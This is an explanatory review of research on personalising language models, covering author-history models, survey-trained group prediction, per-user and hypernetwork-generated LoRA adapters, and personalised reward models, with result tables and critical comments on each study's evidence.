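It is much easier to learn that someone is over 45 than to collect their old posts. But *Large Human Language Models* (Soni, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) argues that models should account for more than the groups a person belongs to. Groups often have arbitrary boundaries, and people belong to several of them to different degrees. A fixed label also cannot show changes in a person's mood or circumstances.

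A year later, *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of information. It used HaRT to represent individual history and, for the combination, a version called GRIT that was also trained to predict the author's age or a personality score from the user state. The table shows the version trained to predict age. The first two columns give correlations between the predicted and true values for each person, where higher is better.

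| Model | Age | Openness to new ideas | Stance (F1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no information about people | 0.839 | 0.521 | 68.6 | 36.4 |
| HaRT, individual history | 0.868 | 0.619 | 71.1 | 28.2 |
| GRIT, history and age | 0.890 | 0.658 | 70.8 | 31.8 |

GRIT predicted facts about a person better than HaRT did, but was worse at predicting their words. Its lead on age is unsurprising, since it had trained on that task. Its lead on openness, however, suggests that learning to predict one trait made the user state more informative about another.

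On single texts, HaRT and GPT-2 performed about equally well. HaRT had the highest score on stance detection and on three tests with product and service reviews, but its lead over GPT-2 was not statistically significant on any of them. The review data also had no author histories, so HaRT could not use information about individual authors.

To test group information alone, Soni and colleagues used a BERT model trained to predict authors' age groups. On the review tests, it scored within a point of both GPT-2 and HaRT, but a difference between BERT and GPT-2 could have many causes besides the training on age.

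GRIT also does not receive the author's age as an input. It learns to infer age from writing, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer tells a model which group a person belongs to. Neither kind of information has a clear advantage here for predicting single texts.

### Author history in a larger model

HaRT has a little over 100 million weights, and a larger model might already handle different authors well. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the idea on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*. Llama can read thousands of tokens at once, so they dropped the user state and placed an author's texts one after another. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters with and without the author's other texts. The table gives F1 scores.

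| Task | Text alone | With the author's other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Stars for film reviews | 66.4 | 67.5 |
| Stars for business reviews | 70.9 | 74.4 |
| Stars for book reviews | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Stars for electronics reviews | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Stance in tweets | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Sentiment in tweets | 76.4 | 76.1 |

An author's history helped on all four kinds of review, by up to 3.9 points, but not on tweets, where most authors have little or no history. It also improved estimates of bloggers' ages. On bloggers' occupations, it made no difference in the main run but added about 5 points in each of two repeats, so the result of a single run can be misleading.

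The gains depended on fine-tuning the model to use the history. When Soni and colleagues froze Llama and trained only a linear classifier, adding the author's other texts lowered the score on all six tasks in the table. Putting the texts in a prompt for the chat version of Llama raised three of the six scores and lowered three, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. So a user who pastes old reviews into a prompt for a model of this size can't count on better predictions. Newer and larger models may use them better.

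Continued pretraining on texts grouped by author made the frozen features more useful. A linear classifier given the author's history scored 66.8 on business reviews with the new features, up from 63.4 before the continued pretraining. But much of this gain came from the extra training text. As a control, Soni and colleagues trained Llama on the same texts one at a time and gave the classifier no history. The author-aware version scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than this control on reviews, but lower on both kinds of tweet.

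A person's history can also mislead a model. One Yelp reviewer had written mostly long, angry complaints, then gave a restaurant four stars in a short, enthusiastic review. The model without history predicted four stars, but the one with history predicted one. Someone who usually complains is more likely to be complaining again, but the text of the new review should have outweighed that. Soni and colleagues suggest that future work select only the relevant parts of a person's history.

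### Predicting groups left out of a survey

Opinion surveys are useful for studying how people differ because they ask everyone the same questions. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used survey data to train models to predict how a group would answer. The prompt gives a group, such as people in the southern United States, and a multiple-choice question. The model assigns a probability to each answer, and training reduces the KL divergence between those probabilities and the distribution of the group's real answers.

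The training data covered 22 groups and 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For the main test, Suh and colleagues used about 500 questions from other Pew surveys. They measured error by Wasserstein distance, the amount of probability that must move between answers multiplied by how far it moves along the scale. Predicting "somewhat likely" when most people said "very likely" therefore counts as a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely".

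A uniform guess, which gives every answer the same probability, has a distance of 0.178 from the real answers. Two samples of the same group differ by about 0.031, which is roughly the best any model could do. With the best prompt, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 0.173, hardly better than the uniform guess, and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.138. Fine-tuning lowered these distances to 0.106 and 0.094. Across four models, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 40%. The paper's summary gives 46% as the upper figure, which its table does not support. The improvement was about as large on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

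Suh and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned Llama 2 on groups that were not in its training data. For each group, they measured how much of the gap between the original model and that group's sampling limit the fine-tuning had closed. The average was 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data. It was 44.7% for four age groups, although the training data had not described anyone by age, and 43.1% for other new groups.

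The model could have produced these figures by learning how Americans in general answer surveys, which would bring it closer to every group at once. To test whether it adapts to the group in the prompt, Suh and colleagues asked it to answer as one education group and compared its answers with those of another. Real people's answers differ more as the difference in their education grows. The fine-tuned model showed a similar pattern and the original model did not, so fine-tuning had taught it to respond to the group label.

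For education, the training data included only college graduates and people who had not finished high school. Most of the new education levels lie between these two, so the model may have needed only to interpolate. A group unlike any in the training data would be a harder test. Suh and colleagues also leave open how well the method works for combinations of traits, such as young conservatives, and for opinions that change over time.

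More survey data would probably help, but slowly. A quarter of the training data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would bring the 7-billion-weight Mistral model from 0.096 to about 0.07, which is still more than twice the sampling limit.

Even a perfect prediction for a group gives limited information about its members. If 60% of a group support a policy, the best guess for any one member is support, and that guess is wrong 40% of the time. In the theorem's terms, the group label leaves a margin of only 0.2. Knowing the label improves on guessing without it only if people outside the group mostly oppose the policy.

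## How can a model be fitted to one person from a few examples?

A developer can fit a language model to one person in three main ways: putting some of the person's earlier texts in the prompt, training a LoRA adapter on those texts, or having a second network generate an adapter from them. On public tests, a model with a generated adapter does about as well as one given the person's whole history in its prompt, and it answers more than ten times faster. But all three methods give small gains, and part of what looks like personalisation comes from the model learning the task rather than the person.

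### How researchers test personalisation

Most studies use LaMP, a benchmark from 2023. It has three classification tasks and four writing tasks, according to *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024). In the classification tasks, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags someone will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will give a product. In three of the writing tasks, it writes a headline for a journalist's article, writes a title for a researcher's abstract, or rewrites a tweet in its author's style. The fourth relies on private data, so most studies leave it out. Some also have the model sort a journalist's articles into 15 news categories. The organisers withhold the official test sets, so studies such as *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) report results on the validation data.

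The texts in LaMP are short. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) added four longer tasks: finishing emails and writing abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. One version of each task tests the model on people who are not in the training data. For every task except Reddit posts, which have no dates, another version tests it on later texts by people who are in the training data.

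Both benchmarks score writing with ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words and is the harmonic mean (F1) of the share of the model's words that appear in the person's text and the share of the person's words that appear in the model's. ROUGE-L does the same for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

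A text can share many words with someone's writing without sounding like them. Suppose a reviewer wrote "honestly the best kettle ever". The bland sentence "this is the best kettle" contains three of those five words, so it scores 0.6 for word overlap. "Tbh best kettle i've had" sounds much more like the reviewer but contains only two of the words, so it scores 0.4.

The tasks also supply much of the content the model is meant to write. For a product review, LongLaMP gives the model the product description, the star rating and a detailed summary of the person's experience. GPT-3.5 scored 0.275 on ROUGE-1 with that information alone, and 0.286 when Kumar and colleagues added four of the person's earlier reviews. Scores for emails rose far more, from 0.177 to 0.349 with a small Llama 2 model, perhaps because people reuse greetings, signatures and stock phrases. ROUGE is still standard despite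 these problems. *Less Is Personal*, a September 2026 study of how little information a user profile needs, uses it for all its writing tasks.

### Earlier texts in the prompt

Putting a person's texts in the prompt requires no training, but the model has to process them again with every request, so most developers include only a few. BM25, a common search method, picks the texts that share the most distinctive words with the request. Developers can also have a model summarise the person's history in advance and add the summary to the prompt.

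The search can be slow. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) reports that searching with a neural network added 10 to 30 seconds per request, while the small model took about an eighth of a second to answer. On many LaMP tasks, the neural search was not significantly better than BM25. These timings are old, but they explain why later studies often use BM25.

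### An adapter trained for each person

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, proposed training a separate adapter for every user. They call the method OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User". PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA. They first trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on each task using other people's data, then froze it and trained a small LoRA adapter on one person's history.

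The table compares adapters with BM25 search. Rating error is the average number of stars by which a prediction misses, so lower is better.

| Task | No personal information | Four past items in the prompt | Adapter | Adapter and four past items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Film tags, accuracy | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Product ratings, error | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
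| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

Combining an adapter with a prompt is best on every task except ratings, and neither is clearly better alone. Several of the differences are small in absolute terms. With only 112 ratings to predict, an error of 0.179 rather than 0.223 means missing by about 20 stars in total rather than 25.

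Adapters have a clearer advantage when nothing in the person's history resembles the request. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 least relevant items from each history. With one of these items in the prompt, accuracy on citations was 62.6%, lower than with no personal information. The adapter's accuracy remained at 68.3%. An adapter can learn a general habit from many texts unrelated to the request, while a single irrelevant example in a prompt may only make the model's prediction worse.

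These results don't show that OPPU works with a few examples. The test set was the 100 people with the longest histories, which averaged from 56 items for film tags to 960 for product ratings. In a smaller test on less active users, OPPU also did better than the alternatives, but its lead grew with the length of the history.

### Generating an adapter from a profile

Training an adapter takes about 20 seconds per person, so training adapters for a million people would take around 237 days on the same hardware. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Profile-to-PEFT, which avoids training each adapter separately. It generates the adapter with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights.

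The base language model first summarises the person's habits, such as a preference for tagging films by plot rather than style. This summary and the two past items that BM25 ranks as most relevant to the current request form the user profile, p. A frozen embedding model then converts p into e, a fixed-length list of numbers.

The hypernetwork has to produce different matrices for different parts of the language model. For each one, it therefore receives e along with two learned codes, one for the type of matrix, m, and one for the layer, l:

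input = [e, code for m, code for l]

In these experiments, the adapter changes two attention matrices in every layer. For each one, the hypernetwork outputs a long list of numbers, which the software reshapes into two LoRA matrices, A and B, with a rank of 8. The hypernetwork can produce all these lists at once, so generating the whole adapter takes a single pass.

To train the hypernetwork, Tan and colleagues split each training user's data at some time t. The hypernetwork generates an adapter from the profile before t, and the adapted model tries to predict what the person wrote or chose afterwards. With θ for the hypernetwork's weights, the loss is

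loss(θ) = average over users of L(base model + adapter_θ(p before t), data from t onwards)

where L is the usual fine-tuning error. The base model stays frozen, and the error signal passes back through it and the adapter to the hypernetwork. The method therefore needs no ready-made adapters to copy. A new person only needs a profile.

### How generated adapters compare

Tan and colleagues tested Profile-to-PEFT on people whose data was not used to train the hypernetwork, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the base model. The table shows average accuracy for citations, film tags and news categories, and average ROUGE-1 for six writing tasks.

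| Method | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.505 | 0.287 | 32 ms |
| Two past items in the prompt | 0.507 | 0.301 | 45 ms |
| Summary and two past items in the prompt | 0.565 | 0.312 | 67 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.310 | 462 ms |
| One adapter shared by everyone | 0.522 | 0.295 | 31 ms |
| OPPU | 0.568 | 0.301 | 36 ms |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.580 | 0.322 | 40 ms |

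Profile-to-PEFT has the best averages, but it beats the full history by half a point in accuracy, which is well within the noise for a test with about 1,600 questions. Its lead in ROUGE-1 depends on the tweets, where it scored 0.442 and the next best method scored 0.407. Without the tweets, it ties with the summary prompt at 0.299.

Profile-to-PEFT was best on four of the ten tasks (citations, film tags, paper titles and tweets). On news categories, its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 78.1% for OPPU and 75.0% for the full history. Its average error on product ratings was 0.383 stars, compared with 0.281 for OPPU. OPPU also wrote slightly better headlines and had the best score on abstracts. The summary prompt was best on product reviews, at 0.308 compared with 0.247, and had a small lead on Reddit posts.

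The comparison probably favours Profile-to-PEFT. Its hypernetwork had trained on thousands of other people's examples of the same tasks, while the prompting methods apparently used Qwen2.5 without any such training. OPPU was also weaker here than in its original form, because it trained each adapter from scratch on one person's history without first training the base model on the task.

For more open-ended writing, Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how well each answer suited the person, from 1 to 5. Profile-to-PEFT had the highest average scores, 2.21 for Reddit replies and 2.03 for reactions to news articles, compared with 1.71 and 1.86 for the unadapted model. A 2 on this scale means "minimal personalization", so even the best method did little to make answers personal.

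The savings in time are much clearer than the gains in quality. Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds per person, while training one took 20.4 seconds. The hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours to train, so the method saves time overall only after roughly 1,450 users.

The 40 milliseconds per request presumably exclude those 0.57 seconds. The profile includes items chosen for the current request, so the ideal adapter changes every time. An app that generated a new adapter for each request would be slower than one that put the full history in the prompt. The app could instead build one adapter from the summary and reuse it, but in one test this lowered accuracy from 0.581 to 0.562.

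### People unlike the training users

The people in the main test were a representative sample, so most of them resembled someone in the training data. For a harder test, Tan and colleagues grouped people by the embeddings of their profiles and kept the small groups furthest from everyone else out of the training data.

Profile-to-PEFT was about as accurate as the full history on these unusual users, at 0.581 compared with 0.575. It was slightly worse on writing, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.326 compared with 0.334 for the full history and 0.329 for the summary prompt. OPPU did worse on both measures, at 0.528 and 0.305, but was the most accurate on product ratings. With a smaller version of Qwen2.5, which has 3 billion weights, Profile-to-PEFT was less accurate on the unusual users than the full history, at 0.533 compared with 0.549.

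Even without personal information, Qwen2.5 was more accurate on the unusual users (0.532) than on the representative sample (0.505), so their choices were no harder to predict even though their profiles were unlike other people's. The split therefore doesn't show how well the method would work for someone whose tastes or standards are unlike anyone else's.

Tan and colleagues also varied the number and diversity of the people in the training data. Using all the training users instead of a fifth of them made little difference. Drawing the users from 50 groups of similar people instead of 10 raised the F1 score for classification on unusual users from about 0.51 to 0.56. This makes sense because a hypernetwork learns how differences between profiles should change the adapter, and a person similar to those already in the data adds little new information. A developer with a limited budget should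 therefore put the variety of users ahead of their number when recruiting.

A further control suggests that much of the gain in accuracy did not depend on the user's own profile. When the hypernetwork received what the paper calls a random user profile, accuracy on the unusual users fell only from 0.581 to 0.570, still well above the 0.536 of a shared adapter. This is possibly because the embedding model's instructions describe the task, so even the wrong person's profile may produce an adapter that suits it. A "shuffled" profile lowered accuracy further, to 0.535, but the paper does not clearly explain how the two controls differ. With either control, ROUGE-1 fell to about 0.305, which removed most of the improvement in writing.

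### Generating an adapter on a phone

In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google (2026) present a hypernetwork designed for phones, which have enough memory to run a small language model but usually not enough to train one. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, in a data centre. Each phone then uses it to generate an adapter from a few of its owner's texts, and needs to repeat this only occasionally. The phone attaches the adapter to its language model for every request.

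To save space, the hypernetwork reuses the language model already on the phone. A small adapter turns that model into an embedding model, which converts the owner's examples into a single list of numbers. A set of small networks then produces LoRA matrices from the list. Each network first reduces the list to 16 numbers, so every matrix it produces is a mixture of 16 learned matrices, in proportions set by the owner's examples. For a version of Gemma 3 with a billion weights, the smallest hypernetwork adds about 14 million weights, which the phone can delete once it has the owner's LoRA matrices.

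The embedding model first learns to tell people apart by their writing. The whole hypernetwork then learns to turn some of a person's texts into an adapter that helps the language model predict the others. It also learns from a teacher, a language model that has the person's examples in its prompt and has been trained to use them. Training pushes the adapted model's word probabilities towards the teacher's, which is called distillation. The adapter thus imitates the effect of a long prompt, so the phone doesn't have to process one.

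Augenstein and colleagues tested the method on new people, with up to eight examples from each. The table shows ROUGE-1 for Gemma 3 with rank-32 adapters. The percentages are the share of people whose score was better than with one adapter shared by everyone.

| Task | Shared adapter | Examples in the prompt | Adapter trained for each person | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.334 | 0.338 (61%) | 0.335 (56%) | 0.348 (87%) |
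| Reddit posts | 0.269 | 0.267 (41%) | 0.269 (50%) | 0.282 (83%) |
| Paper titles | 0.419 | 0.417 (48%) | 0.419 (49%) | 0.423 (53%) |

The researchers tested two models at two adapter ranks on reviews and Reddit posts, for eight settings in total. Generated adapters improved the score for more than three quarters of people in seven of these settings and for 70% in the eighth. On paper titles, they helped only 51% to 55% of people, barely more than expected by chance.

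This is a fairer comparison with prompting than the one for Profile-to-PEFT, because the prompting method also had an adapter trained on other people's data. The comparison with individually trained adapters is less fair, because each was trained for only two steps. The gains from personalization are small compared with those from training on everyone's data. On product reviews, Gemma 3 scored 0.231 with no adapter, so the shared adapter added about 10 points and the generated one another 1.4.

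The generated adapters depended on whose texts they came from. In a test on product reviews with rank-4 adapters, giving each person an adapter made from someone else's reviews lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.341 to 0.319, below the shared adapter's 0.331.

ROUGE and prediction loss, which measures how well the model predicts the words a person actually wrote, gave nearly opposite rankings. In the setting shown in the table, prompting improved prediction loss for 99% of Reddit users. The generated adapter improved it for only 5%, even though it raised ROUGE-1 for 83%. Augenstein and colleagues wondered whether prompting made the model's predictions too concentrated on a few words, but allowing more random word choices did not raise its ROUGE score. They also trained a version without the teacher, using a penalty that encourages simpler mixtures of the learned matrices. It improved ROUGE-1 for 73%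 of Reddit users and prediction loss for 91%, so it looks safer for a developer who doesn't trust ROUGE.

Augenstein and colleagues warn that hypernetworks and prompting both rely on a new user resembling people in the training data or a blend of them. They expect someone very unusual to benefit only from an adapter trained on that person's own texts. This is plausible but untested, because the unusual users in Profile-to-PEFT were not unusual in this sense. Eight examples may also be too few to train a good adapter for such a person.

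### Adjusting a small part of an adapter

Two other methods from 2026 keep most of an adapter the same for everyone and adjust only a small part for each person. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, use one shared pair of LoRA matrices and place a short list of personal numbers, z, between them:

personal update = B diag(z) A

Each number in z strengthens or weakens one of the adapter's directions. GAIN is similar but scales the model's own features instead. A small encoder computes z from one to eight of the person's examples, so a new user requires no training. A penalty limits how much information z can hold, which discourages the encoder from memorising the topics of those examples. With a single example, removing the penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.416 to 0.268 on one dataset.

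The method, called LatentPersonal, is most useful when examples are scarce. The table compares it with putting the examples in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B. Higher scores mean that the content of the answers suits the person better.

| Dataset | Prompt, 1 example | LatentPersonal, 1 example | Prompt, 8 examples | LatentPersonal, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 3.85 | 5.95 | 5.52 | 6.24 |
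| PRISM | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.84 | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem | 4.87 | 6.14 | 6.39 | 6.42 |
| PIR | 4.19 | 4.38 | 6.51 | 6.58 |

With eight examples, prompting almost matched LatentPersonal on three of the four datasets. On HiCUPID, a set of conversations with an assistant, LatentPersonal's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, was 0.416 with either one example or eight. Its large lead over prompting on that measure with one example (0.416 compared with 0.171) therefore probably comes mostly from learning what answers in the dataset usually look like.

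With one example, LatentPersonal also beat Profile-to-PEFT on most measures, though usually by a small margin. It computed the personal part in 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.05 for Profile-to-PEFT. With eight examples, it took 0.07 seconds.

Park, Kim and Moon (2026) were more concerned with privacy in *PRISP*. Most methods learn the task from other users' data, and some build a person's adapter from other people's adapters, which may contain private information. PRISP instead uses a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from a written description of the task, then fits it to one person using their ten most recent items, without any data from other users in the benchmark.

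PRISP places a small square matrix C between the LoRA matrices B and A, making the update BCA. It freezes A and trains B and C in a single pass through the ten items. Adding C helped a lot in one test, where accuracy on film tags was 41.2% with C and 26.7% without it. Training B alone could already produce any matrix that B and C produce together, so the added flexibility that Park and colleagues credit can't fully explain the benefit. C more likely helps by speeding up learning in a very short training run.

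Using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, PRISP had an average score of 0.378 across six LaMP tasks, compared with 0.355 for OPPU. OPPU had the same ten personal items, plus 50 examples of each task from other people, which is far fewer than usual. PRISP did better on all the classification and rating tasks, worse on paper titles and tweets, and about the same on headlines. These results suggest that ten examples are enough to learn something about a person's choices, but there is less evidence that they are enough to learn a person's style.

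### Models that only accept prompts

Users of many commercial models cannot attach an adapter, because the provider only lets them send a prompt and receive an answer. *MoF* (Park, 2026) personalises such models with two small networks. The first chooses which of the person's past items to put in the prompt. The commercial model then writes several candidate answers, and the second network picks the one that the person seems most likely to prefer, much as a personal reward model would.

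Both networks contain several scoring components shared by all users. A person's history determines how much each component counts, so new users need neither training nor stored weights of their own. Park trained the system on 100 people and tested it with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 others. Accuracy on film tags was 57.7%, compared with 50.8% for a prompt with four past items chosen by BM25 and 39.1% with no personal information. The average error on product ratings was 0.354 stars, compared with 0.449 for the BM25 prompt and 0.515 with no personal information. However, the user has to pay for several answers to get one.

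This help may matter less for newer commercial models. All the main experiments described here used GPT-3.5 or models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and Augenstein and colleagues note that learning from examples in the prompt works much better in larger models. A prompt can also describe the person's preferences instead of including their old texts. When Chen and colleagues gave an unadapted model such a description, written by a human who had read the earlier conversations, its answers became substantially more personal. With a large model, it is therefore worth trying a few sentences about what someone wants before any kind of adapter.

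## Do learned preferences carry over to new users and new kinds of text?

In tests on real people, a model trained on many people's choices between pairs of answers can predict a new person's choices 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the most recent tests, fitting the model to that person's own choices added only one or two percentage points. Preferences learned on one kind of text carry over unevenly to another. Training on synthetic preferences for the new kind of text raises scores a lot but makes a model's answers much more alike.

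### Learning from pairs of answers

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the one they prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the choice a person made. This raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

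Developers can then use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. They can also generate several answers with the language model and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which is called best-of-N sampling.

Most reward models give an answer the same score for every user, so they run into posterior drift when people prefer different answers to the same prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could pick, from several candidates, the answer that suits a particular preference. The best model did so only 49% of the time.

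### A few numbers for each person

A separate reward model for each person would need far more comparisons than anyone is likely to make. Factored rewards get around this by splitting the score into parts that everyone shares and weights that belong to one person, u:

r_u(x, y) = w_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y)

The K basis scores, φ, might measure qualities such as formality or brevity. They are learned from many users' comparisons, along with each user's weights, so nobody has to choose them in advance. For a new user, the basis scores stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict a person's tastes from a few of their ratings and many from other people.

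Two methods work this way. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computes the basis scores with a linear layer on top of a frozen reward model, and requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. PReF, introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), allows any weights but penalises large ones.

Suppose there are two basis scores, one for thoroughness and one for brevity, with weights w and 1 − w. A new user sees a long answer that scores 2 for thoroughness and 0 for brevity, and a short one that scores 0 and 2. The user picks the short one. Its lead is

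2(1 − w) − 2w = 2 − 4w

which is largest when w = 0. After one comparison, the best fit is that this person cares only about brevity.

Next, the user picks an answer that scores 3 for thoroughness and 0 for brevity over one that scores 0 and 1. This answer's lead is 3w − (1 − w), or 4w − 1. Raising w makes the second choice more likely and the first less likely, and the best fit to both is w = 0.375, where the two leads are equal. Brevity still has more weight than thoroughness, but no longer has all of it. If one answer in a new pair is a point more thorough and the other is a point briefer, the model predicts a 56% chance that the user will choose the briefer one. After the first comparison alone, it would have predicted 73%.

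To learn more from each comparison, PReF shows the user the pair of answers for which the predicted preference varies most across the weights that are still plausible. For example, someone who has only compared long answers with short ones might next see a formal answer and a casual one. In one test, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, using basis scores learned entirely from simulated users. After 15 comparisons, each volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answers and versions adapted to their weights. They preferred the adapted versions 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This is encouraging, but the volunteers never compared their own version with one adapted to somebody else, so some of the preference may be for rewritten answers regardless of whose weights were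 used.

### Real people and simulated ones

Most later studies use the same three datasets. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries who chatted with 21 language models. TL;DR contains human annotators' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, and researchers usually keep only the 40 or so annotators who made at least 50 choices. PersonalLLM uses simulated users, each of which is a random mixture of ten existing reward models.

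PersonalLLM is an easy test for factored rewards because it builds every user's score as a weighted sum of ten shared scores, which is the structure the method assumes. When its users varied most, Bose and colleagues reported 93.3% accuracy on new users for LoRe and 86.4% for a single Bradley–Terry model shared by everyone.

More surprisingly, with about four comparisons from each new person in PRISM, LoRe was right 71.0% of the time, ten points more than the shared model. But two later studies retested LoRe and did not reproduce this lead: *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, April 2026).

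The table shows accuracy on new PRISM users and includes two older methods, VPL and PAL. VPL encodes a person's past choices as a vector, which the reward model takes as input along with each answer. PAL represents a person as a mixture of shared prototypes.

| Method | Original LoRe test | January 2026 test | April 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
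| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| The later study's own method | – | 65.2% | 61.6% |

The April test used a much smaller base model, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The original and January tests had very similar set-ups, and both averaged over 20 random divisions of the users, so it is unclear why LoRe did so much better in the original. In both later tests, LoRe scored at most about a point below the shared model, so personalisation did not help.

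PReF did not transfer well either. Lee and colleagues found that its accuracy on the most varied PersonalLLM users fell from 94.4% for those in the training data to 81.1% for new ones, well below the shared model's 90.5%.

### Learning where to start

The worked example shows why a few comparisons can do harm. One choice was enough to push the weight on thoroughness all the way to zero. Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, avoids this by learning a good starting point, w_0, and taking only a short step from it:

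w_u = w_0 − α × (gradient of the user's loss at w_0)

where α sets the length of the step. In the example, if w starts at 0.5 and α is 0.05, the first comparison moves it to 0.4.

The method learns the starting point from people in the training data. For each person, it takes a step using a tenth of their comparisons and tests the new weights on the rest. It then adjusts w_0 and the basis scores so that the same step would have worked better. People for whom the new weights still fit badly count for more in this adjustment. Using more than two basis scores made little difference.

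On PRISM, the method was right 65.2% of the time for new users, one point more than the shared model. Part of that gain comes from a newer base model, since accuracy was 64.9% with the older one that most competing methods apparently used. Fitting each person's weights without the learned starting point gave only 63.1%. On TL;DR, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons, the method scored between 69.0% and 69.8% depending on the set-up, compared with about 68% for the shared model.

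Cai and colleagues also varied the number of examples from each new user. Every method they compared became more accurate with more examples. Meta Reward Modeling was the most accurate at every number they tested, and its lead was largest when examples were scarce.

The emphasis on badly served people had a small effect. For the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest scores, average accuracy was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. Both figures are worse than guessing, but that may be mostly luck, because each new person in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM has only about nine test comparisons. If everyone had nine and the model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the lowest tenth would still average about 37%.

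### Reading examples or fitting weights

VPL and similar methods take a person's comparisons as input and leave the model's weights unchanged, while LoRe and PAL fit new parameters to them. Cai and colleagues found that the first approach works better when there are few comparisons, because they are not enough to determine new parameters. On PRISM, three methods that take comparisons as input scored between 64.0% and 64.5%, higher than LoRe and PAL. On TL;DR, which has 50 comparisons per new user, LoRe scored slightly higher than VPL.

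But the shared model scored 64.2% on PRISM without any examples. The advantage of reading them was mostly that it did no harm.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar pattern with simulated users. With five answers from each new user, VPL and PReF were effectively tied at 78% and 77%. With 20 answers, PReF rose to 85%, while VPL reached only 80%. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that VPL did worse than both LoRe and PAL on PRISM. The differences between methods on real people are often about a point, so the details of each team's setup may matter more than the general approach.

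*Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) argues that a reward model should also train on a new user's examples at the time of use. The paper tests this only on constructed or simulated users, so it cannot settle the question for real ones.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

Someone who has made one choice and someone who has made twenty consistent ones may get the same weights, though the second person's weights are much more reliable. Lee and colleagues' method, Variational Reward Factorization, therefore represents a person's taste as a bell curve with a mean and a variance.

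An encoder reads each comparison and produces a position m_i and a variance v_i. The method combines them so that the more certain estimates count for more:

variance = 1 / Σ(1/v_i)

position = variance × Σ(m_i/v_i)

Suppose 0 stands for a casual taste and 1 for a formal one. If one comparison gives an estimate of 0 with a variance of 1, and another gives 1 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.2 with a variance of 0.8. Several shared styles each have their own curve and basis score, and the person's weight on each style depends on how close their curve is to that style's curve.

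The method also becomes less confident when the basis scores disagree about a pair of answers. It divides the average lead by

√(1 + π × variance of the leads / 8)

before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. If one basis score favours answer A by 4, another favours B by 2, and they have equal weight, the average lead is 1 and the variance is 9. The predicted probability that the person prefers A falls from 73% to 62%.

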